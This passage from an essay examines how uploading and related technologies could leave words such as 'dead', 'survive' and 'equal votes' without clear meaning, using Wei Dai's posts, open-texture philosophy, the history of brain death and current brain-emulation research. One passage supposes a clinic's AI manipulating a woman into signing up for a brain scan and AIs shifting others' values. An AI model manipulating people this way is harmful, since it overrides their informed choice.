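People might have time to agree on what these words should mean before many of them needed to, but Dai gave a reason to doubt this in 2018. He argued that even well-meaning AI could bring people new power and new situations too fast for their values. He based this on a known weakness of machine learning, that a system trained on one range of examples can fail badly on examples outside it. He said human values probably have the same weakness, since people also formed them in a limited range of situations,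 and their moral development might not keep up with new ones.

Dai listed other ways that helpful AI could lead people's values astray. It could offer new pleasures that part of us can't resist. By looking for whatever its users like most, it would in effect search for the inputs on which their judgment fails. It could also produce, at their request, the persuasive but false arguments that he warned Shah about. He accepted that new technology would bring some of these problems without AI, but he worried that AI would by default speed up the technology more than it sped up our understanding of how to handle it.

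Dai's second problem was deliberate manipulation. If many people have AIs, each person has a reason to use theirs to change what others value, and he thought attack was easier than defence. An attacker can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, which nobody knows how to write down as a goal. Words without a clear meaning make this worse. A clinic's AI trying to persuade the woman that the scan would save her life can easily measure its success by whether she signs. Her own assistant can't reply that the clinic has the facts wrong, because the facts don't decide whether the scan would save her life.

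Dai had described the underlying difficulty six years earlier, with a story about a robot that collects spare change. The robot pictures the world as everyday objects, and its goal refers to coins. A prankster replaces this picture with particle physics, which has no coins in it, and the robot crashes because its goal no longer refers to anything. Dai thought people were in a similar position. Our everyday picture of the world treats "me" and "other people" as basic things, although physics does not. We get by because we keep the everyday picture and consult physics only when we need it. He doubted that this would keep working when people had countless copies of themselves, or merged into group minds with no clear boundaries.

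One reader answered that he saw no crisis, because he did not struggle to apply morality in daily life. Dai replied that most people don't have to deal with the problem right away but will eventually. The reader was content to leave it to minds that had a million copies of themselves, since they would be cleverer than he was and might never exist. That would be reasonable if technology kept advancing at its present speed.

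### One person, many votes

Another comment on Dai's story was about people who value equality and want everyone's views to count equally, perhaps through ordinary voting. The commenter asked what they should do when one person can make a huge number of copies of themselves, and added that many modern values assume nobody can divide, copy or merge a mind and become hard to apply without that assumption.

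If people could make digital copies of themselves, "equal votes" could reasonably mean one vote for each copy or one vote shared between a person and her copies. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 voters want a new road, and one of the 40 opponents makes 21 copies of herself. If each copy has a vote, the road loses by 61 to 60, and people could win elections by buying computers to run more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about AI systems, arguing that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. If the 22 versions share a single vote, the road wins by 60 to 40. But after twenty years the 22 may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each would still have only one twenty-second of her neighbour's vote.

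One proposal is to grant votes only at birth. A person who uploads destructively keeps her vote, and copies must decide together how to cast the one they share. This stops people from gaining votes by copying themselves, but it works less well once digital people can have children. Karnofsky imagines couples creating a child whose mind is a hybrid of their own. If two copies of the same woman did this, the child would be almost exactly a third copy, but it would have been born and so would have a new vote.

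People ask assistants for equal treatment in small matters more often than they ask for help designing a voting system. A grandfather might tell his assistant to divide $600,000 equally among his four grandchildren when he dies. By then one of them, Leo, exists in three versions. The grandfather meant "equally" sincerely but never thought about copies. If the assistant divides the money among four people, each of the other grandchildren gets $150,000 and the three Leos share $150,000. If it divides the money among six, each gets $100,000 and the Leos together get half the estate.

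### Other technologies that would strain words

The argument does not depend on uploading, because a century of progress in a decade could bring other technologies that change or preserve minds. Several would be attractive for reasons unrelated to labour.

| Technology | Words it would strain |
|---|---|
| Memory editing, which removes or adds memories | "I remember", "I promised", "I know what happened" |
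| Merging minds, which turns two people into one | "we", "my husband", "my vote" |
| Reviving preserved brains, years after the person's legal death | "dead", "widow", "heir" |
| Preference shaping, which lets people choose what they will want | "what I want", "of my own free will" |
| Running emulations at different speeds | "next year", "soon", "a life sentence" |

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who uses preference shaping to make it much harder for him to change his mind, and to alter his children's beliefs too. Preference shaping bears on intent alignment more than the other technologies do, because an assistant that tries to do what he wants would have helped to decide what he wants. If he had said beforehand "never let me become a fanatic", and afterwards asked the assistant to ignore this, either instruction could count as what he wants.

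Having five possible technologies makes it more likely that at least one arrives soon. But all five depend on understanding the brain in great detail, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the increase smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 30% chance of arriving in a given decade. The probability of at least one arriving would be 83% if the chances were independent, but still 30% if the technologies always succeeded or failed together.

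### From possible to daily

If uploading arrives and some people want it, those who already let an assistant run their finances and medical appointments would probably consult it about a scan too, especially if the options changed every few months. A legislature could require a human lawyer and a waiting period before any scan, as many places do for other serious decisions. That would keep assistants out of the decision, but they would still have to deal with its consequences.

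Those consequences would also reach people who had not uploaded. In Karnofsky's scenario, digital people write emails, hold jobs, marry, and keep in touch with biological friends. He starts with a few tens of thousands of them. If there were 30,000 in a world of eight billion people, and an ordinary person dealt with 500 others at random, only about one person in 500 would know a digital person, and most assistants would never come across one. If one person in a thousand had uploaded, the chance of knowing at least one would be about 39%. So assistants could meet these cases often while uploading remained rare, but only if there were millions of uploads.

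Even if such cases become common, each might leave words without a clear meaning only until people agree on how to talk about the new technology. In Karnofsky's scenario, wise regulators have decided in advance that copies have rights of their own and owe their creators nothing. Once everyone accepts a rule like that, past usage settles who owns what, and the assistant can look up the answer.

The important number, then, is how many technologies are in that interval at once. Suppose that each decade brings one technology that makes the meaning of some words unclear, and that courts, lawmakers and ordinary speakers take fifteen years to settle what those words mean. On average, 1.5 technologies will have unsettled words at any moment. Now suppose that research speeds up tenfold, so that one such technology arrives each year. If settling the words still takes fifteen years, fifteen technologies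 will have unsettled words at once. If AI helps people settle them five times faster, in three years, the number will be three, which is still twice the original 1.5. The number falls below its original level only if agreement speeds up more than technology does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that human decisions could speed up so much. They compare the accelerated decade to a century in which technology advanced as it did but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also contrasts the pace of AI with that of human institutions, using aviation as its example. Everybody wanted safe flights, yet it took fifty years to cut the death rate per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. Aviation may be too pessimistic a comparison, because engineers had to learn how to prevent crashes, whereas a parliament could decide in an afternoon who owns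 an uploaded woman's house.

It could not decide so easily whether she had survived. The assistant can learn from a law whose signature the bank will accept, but property law does not settle what it should say to a daughter who asks whether she should grieve, or to a dying man who asks whether the scan would save him.

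## The view that technology has always unsettled concepts and people adapt

A third view is that new inventions have left people unsure how to use important words before, and that doctors, lawmakers, scientists and ordinary speakers have found ways to carry on. If that is the normal pattern, concept breakdown is neither purely hypothetical nor about to become overwhelming. People would get used to uploading as they did to earlier inventions, and assistants could follow whatever usage people settled on.

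No single author defends this whole view. Philosophers of language have explained why any word can lack a clear meaning in a situation its users never imagined, and philosophers of technology have collected cases where this happened. The claim that people adapt rests largely on one of those cases, brain death, so its strength depends on how well people adapted in that case.

### Why any word can run out

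The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most of our words for things in the world have "open texture". According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), this means that however tightly we define such a word, there remain possible situations, some of them remote, in which there would be no right answer to whether it applies.

Waismann imagined checking whether there is a cat next door. He goes in, sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, nothing that English speakers have said or done would settle whether it was still a cat. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* mentions two more of Waismann's examples, a friend who disappears and gold that is radioactive. In the gold example, a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. We could add a line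 to the definition to cover this case, but we can't foresee every other case.

A vague word such as "warm" has borderline cases today, whereas a word with open texture may have none among the things people have encountered so far. Waismann called open texture something like the possibility of vagueness.

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, made a similar point a year later with the example of a goldfinch. Suppose we make sure that the bird in the garden is a goldfinch, and it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin thought that words would fail us, and that we would not say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. But according to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, he also held that someone who claims to know there is a goldfinch needs only enough evidence for present purposes, and needn't rule out every imaginable alternative. By the same standard, the woman's instruction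 to keep her alive was clear enough on the day she gave it.

According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what we can know. A cat that revives after death might just have an undiscovered organ, in which case the problem is missing information, which a vet could supply. More importantly for the third view, open texture shows that any word could fail but not how often words do. Imagined cases, such as a cat growing to the size of a house, can't show that such failures are ordinary. That evidence has to come from technology people have lived with.

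### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Several philosophers at Dutch universities, including Jeroen Hopster, Guido Löhr, Philip Nickel and Ibo van de Poel, study "conceptual disruption", in which technology unsettles the concepts people use to describe and judge their actions. Hopster and Löhr (2023) distinguish three kinds of disruption in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*.

A conceptual gap opens when no existing concept fits something new. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a humanoid robot. People feel upset when somebody kicks the robot, as they would if it were a person. They also expect companies to design it responsibly, an expectation that doesn't apply to persons. Neither "person" nor "device" seems to cover both reactions.

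In an overlap, two or more concepts fit the same thing but conflict. A genetically modified tomato, for example, is natural in some ways and artificial in others. Hopster and Löhr's main example is love between a human and a robot. A good enough robot could love someone if love is a matter of how a partner speaks and behaves, but today's robots can't if love requires real feelings and intentions.

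In a misalignment, an existing concept seems to apply clearly, but the result conflicts with people's values. For example, responsibility traditionally requires control. If a military drone chooses its own target and hits civilians by mistake, perhaps nobody had enough control to be responsible, and many people find that conclusion unacceptable. Some philosophers have proposed a new notion, "meaningful human control", which would keep a human answerable.

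Overlaps come closest to concept breakdown, because a competent speaker could defend using either word. But many overlaps are harmless, since a shopper can buy the tomato without deciding whether it is natural. Gaps can also lead to breakdown when somebody has to act and has only the old words to use. In a misalignment, an assistant could easily work out what a word applied to, but people would dislike the answer.

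Van de Poel and colleagues, like Hopster and Löhr, think disruption is common, but they do not count how often it happens. Van de Poel and colleagues write that technology has always had profound implications for people and society, though their example, the contraceptive pill, is mostly about changes in how people lived, such as marrying later and more women studying law and medicine. Hopster and Löhr say that emerging technologies "frequently" disturb settled norms. They list claims by other writers that social media has changed what a friend is, that artificial wombs will challenge the concept of a mother, and that synthetic biology puts pressure on the concept of life. A list like this can't show how often new technology disrupts concepts, because philosophers who were looking for disruptions compiled it, and nobody has listed the inventions that didn't change what words mean.

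*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, 2023) also gives reasons why conceptual disruptions would be hard to count. One person may think no existing concept fits a new technology, while another thinks more than one does. A robot that blurs the line between living and lifeless things may hardly trouble a community that already thinks of objects as having agency. Some changes are "silent", as when people began to speak of digital well-being or genetic privacy without any crisis over "well-being" or "privacy". And some boundaries, such as the one between the inside and outside of a body, were never clear, so a new device only makes people notice the vagueness.

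Hopster and Löhr describe adaptation as work that people have to do, and they expect disruptions to leave us with worse moral guidance if nobody attends to them. Hopster also calls recent and coming changes in society unprecedented. People who hold the third view therefore use Hopster and Löhr's evidence that disruption is ordinary, but add their own confidence that the work will get done.

### How brain death became a kind of death

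Before the 1950s, a person who stopped breathing soon lost their heartbeat and all brain activity, so it made no difference which of these losses "dead" referred to. Then, during a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, hospital staff kept paralysed patients alive for weeks by pumping air into their lungs by hand. Ventilators soon replaced hand pumping. They could also keep the heart beating in someone whose brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1959 two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 patients in this condition.

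*Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes patients on ventilators who were dead by the test of breathing and brain activity but alive by the test of the heart. Doctors and relatives did not know how to treat them. Turning off the ventilator might be killing a patient or letting one die, and removing a kidney might be a rescue or an assault. The word "dead" met all four conditions for concept breakdown: "dead" and "alive" were both defensible answers, the medical facts were known, nobody had ever needed to choose between the heart and the brain, and a doctor would act differently on each answer.

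In August 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed a new criterion for death, which it called irreversible coma. Under the proposal, doctors would check that the patient did not respond, move, breathe unaided or show reflexes, confirm this with a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and repeat the tests a day later. The committee said the change was needed because patients in this state were a burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and because the old criteria caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. The first human heart transplant had taken place eight months earlier.

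In 1970, Kansas passed the first American state law recognising the new criterion. In 1980, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. Most states adopted the act or something close to it.

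| Year | Step | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Copenhagen doctors ventilate polio patients for weeks | |
| 1959 | Mollaret and Goulon describe 23 patients | 7 |
| 1968 | Harvard committee proposes its criterion | 9 |
| 1970 | Kansas recognises brain death in law | 2 |
| 1980 | Commission approves the model act | 10 |
| 1991 | New Jersey lets people refuse the brain criterion on religious grounds | 11 |
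| 2021 | Commission starts drafting a revision | 30 |
| 2023 | Commission suspends the revision | 2 |

The United States took 28 years to get from the first long-term ventilation to a model law, 12 of them after the Harvard committee reported. Brain deaths have always been a small share of all deaths. American hospitals now record roughly 15,000 a year, or about one in 180 deaths nationwide. But the stakes are large, because these patients make up most of the country's deceased organ donors, about 10,000 people in 2023.

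### What the law left open

Hopster and Löhr write that the new concept of brain death ultimately resolved the ambiguity. It did for most hospital decisions, since a doctor who finds a patient brain dead in Kansas or California usually knows what to do next. But disputes have continued in three places.

Under the New Jersey law, a person can be alive in one state and dead in another. In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl, brain dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she remained on a ventilator until June 2018. California's death certificate gives a date in 2013, and New Jersey issued another in 2018. If her mother had told an assistant to pay for her daughter's care "as long as she's alive", the right thing to do would have depended on which state's usage her mother had in mind, and her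 mother would have been certain which one she meant.

Another dispute concerns the phrase "all functions of the entire brain". In many patients who pass the bedside tests for brain death, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, still releases hormones that control the body's water balance. Read literally, the act does not count these patients as dead, although doctors across the country declare them dead. The Uniform Law Commission tried to fix the mismatch, but its drafting committee could not agree on whether to change the law to fit the practice, whether families everywhere should be able to refuse the brain criterion, or whether doctors need consent to test for it. The commission suspended the work in September 2023. A month later, American medical societies issued a guideline that lets doctors declare brain death even when the hypothalamus is working, so the law and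 the practice still differ.

The most recent dispute is about the older criterion for death, that the heart has stopped. More than a third of deceased organ donors in the United States die after doctors withdraw life support and the heart stops. Doctors usually wait a few minutes before declaring death, and surgeons then remove the organs, which deteriorate quickly without blood. Around 2020, some American surgeons began using a pump to restore circulation inside the donor's body, which may start the heart beating again. They first clamp the arteries to the head so that no blood reaches the brain.

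In 2021, the American College of Physicians called for a pause. Critics argue that if the donor's circulation can restart, its loss was not irreversible and the donor was not dead under the act. Defenders reply that the heart would not have restarted on its own and nobody was going to resuscitate a patient who had refused it, so the loss was permanent in the sense that matters. The word "irreversible" in the 1980 law had covered both "cannot restart" and "will not restart" until a pump separated the two, much as ventilators had separated the meanings of "dead".

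According to *Brain Death at Fifty*, a collection of essays by specialists, the concept of brain death has been a remarkable success but leaves basic questions open. The contributors debate whether death is the biological failure of the organism to work as a whole, whether a severe enough brain injury can count as death while the body still functions, and whether death is partly a social category that people may define in different ways. Some bioethicists would stop requiring organ donors to be dead, as long as they are dying and have consented. Others would recognize two kinds of death, one biological and one legal and moral.

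In one respect, this history supports the third view more than a tidy solution would have, because hospitals worked with a rule for half a century without agreement on what death is. Hopster and Löhr compare three periods: before ventilators, when people did not need the concept of brain death; after ventilators, when they needed it but lacked it; and after its introduction. The concept was meant to keep "dead" and "alive" usable, and it largely did. It improved on the confused middle period but did not obviously leave people better off than they had been at the start.

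### Keeping the old picture and adding patches

Wei Dai's 2012 post with the coin-collecting robot described people coping by keeping their everyday picture of the world and patching it with physics only where they need to. Someone planning a picnic thinks of the sun as going down, for example, but an engineer aiming a satellite dish has to think of the earth as turning. The brain criterion for death is a similar patch. Doctors kept using "dead" as they always had and added a special test for patients on ventilators.

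Dai called this method "rather clever" because it lets people use physics without deciding which patterns of particles are pain or pleasure, or which are oneself. It did not reassure him, for the same reason. People can leave these questions unanswered until a technology forces them to answer, so they have made little progress on them. He thought we had little idea how to translate our values into a physical picture, and he connected this to two problems he had been working on, what selfishness is and what pain and pleasure are. If a user tells her assistant to put her interests first, and two emulations then have equal claims to be her, her selfish instruction has no clear beneficiary.

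Readers of the post argued about whether losing religion was a reassuring precedent. If someone's whole morality consisted of doing what God wants, losing their faith would seem to take away every reason to act, yet most people who become atheists carry on much as before. One answer was that hardly anyone had lived by such a morality. People had always cared about their families and neighbours too, and they could fall back on that. They would have less to fall back on if the word "me" lost its clear meaning, because so many of their other concerns depend on it.

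The brain death case is more reassuring than the religious one, since "dead" matters as much as almost any word. But people could still assume that each patient was one person with one body, so everyone knew whose death they were arguing about. The same fix would not work for A and B.

### Would the same conditions hold again?

Three conditions helped people deal with brain death. The problem arose more or less in isolation, the medical profession and then lawmakers had the authority to address it, and they had decades to do so. Other cases have gone differently, and faster change does not remove all three conditions at once.

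Past disruptions overlapped. The pill, the ventilator and the heart transplant all changed lives between 1950 and 1970, and transplants helped make it urgent to decide whether a patient kept breathing by a ventilator could be dead. But the pill and the ventilator mostly affected different words, so people could usually settle one set without waiting for the other. Hopster points out that disruptions usually affect clusters of related concepts. Mind uploading would affect an unusually large cluster, because "survive", "mine", "my consent", "my vote" and "my husband" all depend on who counts as the same person. If technological change also speeds up, as supporters of the second view expect, people would have to revise several clusters at once, and a decision about inheritance could undo a decision about marriage.

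The second condition depends on who controls the technology. Every brain-dead patient was in a hospital, on a machine that a doctor had switched on, so a committee of doctors could reach almost every case by changing what doctors did. Experts might have similar control over uploading at first, if scanning a brain required a licensed clinic. They would have less after the scan, when anyone with the file and a computer could start another copy. The experts' authority is also open to question. After astronomers found many objects similar to Pluto beyond Neptune, the International Astronomical Union voted on a new definition of "planet" in 2006, causing an uproar even though little depended on the definition. Hopster asks whether a group of experts should make such decisions alone. The Harvard committee had an interest in the supply of organs, and companies selling scans would have a much stronger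 interest in how "survive" was defined.

Companies that build assistants could become a new kind of authority on what words mean. A company could change how its assistant treats "alive" for all its users at once, far faster than a legislature could act. But nobody has given these companies the right to decide what counts as death, and they might decide differently from one another, as California and New Jersey did.

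If technology changed faster, the third condition would by definition no longer hold, unless people also settled questions faster. In the earlier illustration of the second view, words stay unsettled for fifteen years after a technology arrives. Brain death took 28 years to settle, counting from 1952 to the model act. If one technology that took this long arrived each decade, an average of 2.8 would be unsettled at any time, compared with 1.5 in the illustration, even without faster change. Brain death is a single case and probably a slow one, since people remember it partly because it was so hard to settle.

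### The optimists' answer

Someone who holds the third view can reply that the law changed slowly but the urgent part was settled quickly. The Harvard committee published its criteria within a year of the first heart transplant, and progress was slow in the 16 years before that because few people felt pressure to decide. More pressure might bring faster decisions. Some changes also need neither a committee nor a law. Hopster notes that after contraception became available in the 1960s, many people gave up words such as "chastity" and "purity" for words such as "trust" and "respect".

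Hopster and Löhr stress that people can also adapt to disruptions they only anticipate. The debate about robot love is an example, since few people need an answer yet. Philosophers have also discussed copies of people for decades, though nobody seems to have worked out what to do with ventilated patients before there were any. Still, early discussion can leave much undone. By Hopster and Löhr's account, the robot debate has produced two positions and good arguments, but they expect that if the matter is left to the robot industry, the position that suits the industry will win.

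A reader of Dai's post gave a different reason for optimism. He suggested that children form their values together with their picture of the world, and that both become fixed as they grow up. Older people therefore patch the old picture, while their children take the new one for granted and see no problem. This fits how people got used to many inventions, and a child who grew up with an uploaded grandmother might find it odd that anyone had ever doubted who she was. But this kind of adaptation takes a generation. If several such technologies arrived within one decade, the adults of that decade would have to deal with all of them by patching their old picture.

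The optimists' best evidence is New Jersey's exemption, because it did not require anyone to agree about death. A state could take the same approach to scans and let each person register whether an emulation should count as them. That would help people who had thought about it and registered in time. Anyone who became ill before the register existed would be in the position of Mollaret and Goulon's 23 patients, who were described nine years before there was a criterion for brain death. A decision would have to be made that week, and nobody would have the authority to say what "death" meant.

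## How soon uploading could arrive, with and without AI speeding up the research

The time available to set up a register of people's wishes about scans depends on how soon a clinic could offer a scan. No laboratory has yet emulated a whole animal's brain, not even that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons (nerve cells). But researchers have made parts of the job far cheaper. They disagree about whether a human emulation is a few decades or more than a century away.

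*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary is a simulation. It might copy her style well, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The clinic in the earlier example was offering an emulation, so it would have to preserve the woman's brain, image it, trace its wiring, work out how each connection behaves, and run the result on a computer.

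### Preserving the brain and mapping its wiring

Every method that can trace single connections across a brain works only on dead tissue, so the clinic would have to preserve the brain first. One way to do this, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at low temperature, but nobody can restart a brain preserved this way. According to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* (2026), a 2015 paper showed that the method kept the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains in great detail. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave the method's developers an award for preserving the brain of a large mammal.

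Preservation is useful only if the brain stores long-term memories in its structure and doesn't need constant activity to keep them. The best evidence comes from operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. The review *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Experimenters have also frozen and revived worms that still showed what they had learned beforehand, though *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that no independent laboratory has repeated the result. In both cases the original tissue started working again, which shows that memories can survive a pause in brain activity but not that a scan would capture them.

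To map the wiring, a laboratory cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographs each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as joining two neurons into one. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses, the contact points through which they signal. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

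| Brain | Neurons | Best wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Complete since 1986, with about ten more maps since |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete female brain in 2024, with over 50 million synapses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex in 2025, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex in 2024, with about 16,000 cells |

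The mouse map, from the MICrONS project, covers about 0.2% of the brain, and people have corrected only a small fraction of its neurons. In the human sample, they have fully corrected 104 neurons. The next mouse projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain could take 17 years. Imaging would need 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years and would cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the traced wiring would cost another $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay by one of the researchers behind the 2025 report, now estimates about five years and $100 million. The essay attributes the lower estimate to three advances. Laboratories can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which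 lets them use light microscopes. They can label neurons with proteins so that each lights up in its own colour. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool for tracing neurons, has also sped up the corrections.

These are estimates for a project nobody has completed. MIT's McGovern Institute says a map of the mouse brain is another 10 to 15 years away. Mapping the fly brain took hundreds of scientists six years, with help from AI tools and volunteers who checked the results.

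A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At $100 million for a mouse brain, mapping costs about $1.40 per neuron, and mapping a human brain at that rate would cost about $120 billion. At the roughly $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish projects, it would cost $8.6 trillion. Storage would also be a problem, since the images of one human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives before compression. Zanichelli and colleagues still think that mapping is technically hard rather than physically impossible, because preserved tissue can be kept for as long as the imaging takes.

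### Working out what each connection does

A connectome shows the path of each neuron and how many contacts it makes with its neighbours. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука on whether such a map is enough to run a brain, notes that the map doesn't show how strong the signal at each contact is, how learning changes the contact, or what a burst of a chemical such as octopamine does to the whole system.

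The best-known attempt to fill these gaps is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues in Berkeley. They took the wiring from the map and used software to predict whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as happens when a real fly touches something sweet. When they activated the same cells in living flies to test the model's other predictions, some matched and others did not, so researchers can learn a good deal about a fly from its wiring alone, but not everything.

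Work on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that it is hard to find out what an emulation needs beyond a wiring diagram. Biologists have had the worm's diagram for forty years, yet the neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) did not expect anyone to emulate it until about 2045. If the diagram were nearly enough, somebody would probably have emulated the worm's 302 neurons by now.

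Researchers could record neurons in living animals and adjust the model until it behaves as they do. But no laboratory has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to see single cells fire. Recordings of zebrafish larvae come closest, covering about 80% of the brain, but they are usually too slow to catch individual signals. The record in mice is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recordings of mammals for the foreseeable future.

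They suggest learning the rule that connects structure to behaviour in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to mammals. A clinic might then not need to record the woman's whole brain while she was alive. Studying *C. elegans* won't reveal how a human brain stores memories of a marriage, so the approach depends on the same rule holding in humans and on the scan capturing whatever details the rule needs.

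Nobody yet knows which details those are. They might include the types of protein at each synapse, hormones, or the cells that surround neurons. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, reports that some researchers also doubt an ordinary computer would be enough. They think the parts of an emulation must physically interact in the same way as the parts of a brain, which might require computers built like nervous systems.

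### Running the model

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain, so five minutes of activity took about ten hours. It gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells.

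Memory limits such models more than processing speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 15–30 kilobytes. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, which is the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of today's largest processors. Human neurons probably need more. Even so, money could solve this step more directly than any other, because large companies already buy more processors than that.

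Speed would matter to the woman, though. An emulation of her running at 1/120th of real speed would take ten hours to answer a question she could have answered in five minutes, so her assistant would not have the answer by the time the bills were due.

### What the simulated fly showed

In March 2026, a start-up called Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly walking across sand, cleaning its antennae and eating banana. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the claim.

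Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published a few days later, was much more modest. The team had joined Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body that other researchers had built. When the fly touched virtual sugar, the program switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. After every 15 milliseconds of simulated brain activity, it read the output of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and turned these into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then moved the body. The team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and called the fly's visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

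The demonstration showed that a brain model built from a connectome can choose between a few actions in a closed loop, where each movement changes what the fly senses next. It did not show that the model was moving the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon's fly had none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it met sugar and otherwise walk would have made much the same video.

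The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that supports brain emulation, made a similar criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that even random signals could look like fly behaviour once they passed through such a body. It wanted researchers to compare activity inside the model with that inside a real fly, and to check whether the model contained anything a particular fly had learned. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long hoped that brain preservation will lead to uploading, called the video misleading. He thought a genuine fly upload was years to decades away.

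In *The digital sphinx*, University of Washington researchers replied by attaching a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and training the connection between them until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the walking could not show that the model was a good copy of a fly's brain. Reviewers mostly agreed with the paper's warning but found weaknesses in the experiment. Worms wriggle rhythmically, so the trained connection might have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. The researchers also hadn't tried shuffling the worm's wiring to see whether it made any difference.

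Andregg replied to his critics that there are different levels of uploading. That may be a reasonable way to describe research, but it creates a small problem for an assistant. Suppose a man had told his assistant in 2025 to put $50,000 into brain preservation as soon as anyone uploaded an animal. In March 2026, a company announced that this had happened, and most specialists who commented said that it hadn't. The assistant could have asked the man what to do, but it would have needed to read past the headlines to know that it should ask.

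### Forecasts for people

According to the Asimov Press essay, people reading it today could plausibly live to see the first emulation of a human brain. Its author, who thought the idea absurd in 2023, now expects this to take a few decades rather than a few years. Hayworth expects human uploading to take many decades, perhaps centuries.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Their median estimates for a successful emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Only about 7% of the scientists invited from a large neuroscience conference replied, as did about 12% of the invited memory specialists. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, and one of the three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation.

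The survey also asked how likely it is that an emulation could in theory be made from a preserved brain's structure, and the median estimate was about 40%. When asked whether a preserved brain would keep enough information for someone to read out at least some long-term memories, respondents gave a median estimate of 41%. Answers to this second question clustered around 75% and around 10%, with fewer near the median.

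Doctors were more doubtful in a later survey, which asked 334 physicians to imagine an elderly patient whose brain had been preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with its structure intact down to the synapses. Preserving Hope's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* reports a median estimate of 25% for the chance that the patient could eventually be revived. Gizmodo reports a median of 72% among neurosurgeons, but describes the question as whether critical psychological information would be preserved. Neither question set a date or required the revival to be an upload.

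Some projects with similar names aim to build a digital twin rather than an upload. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it would be feasible or useful. Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model of one person's brain that is continually updated with measurements of that person. Because it doesn't have to copy every cell, a working digital twin could arrive well before an upload, and the person would still be alive alongside it.

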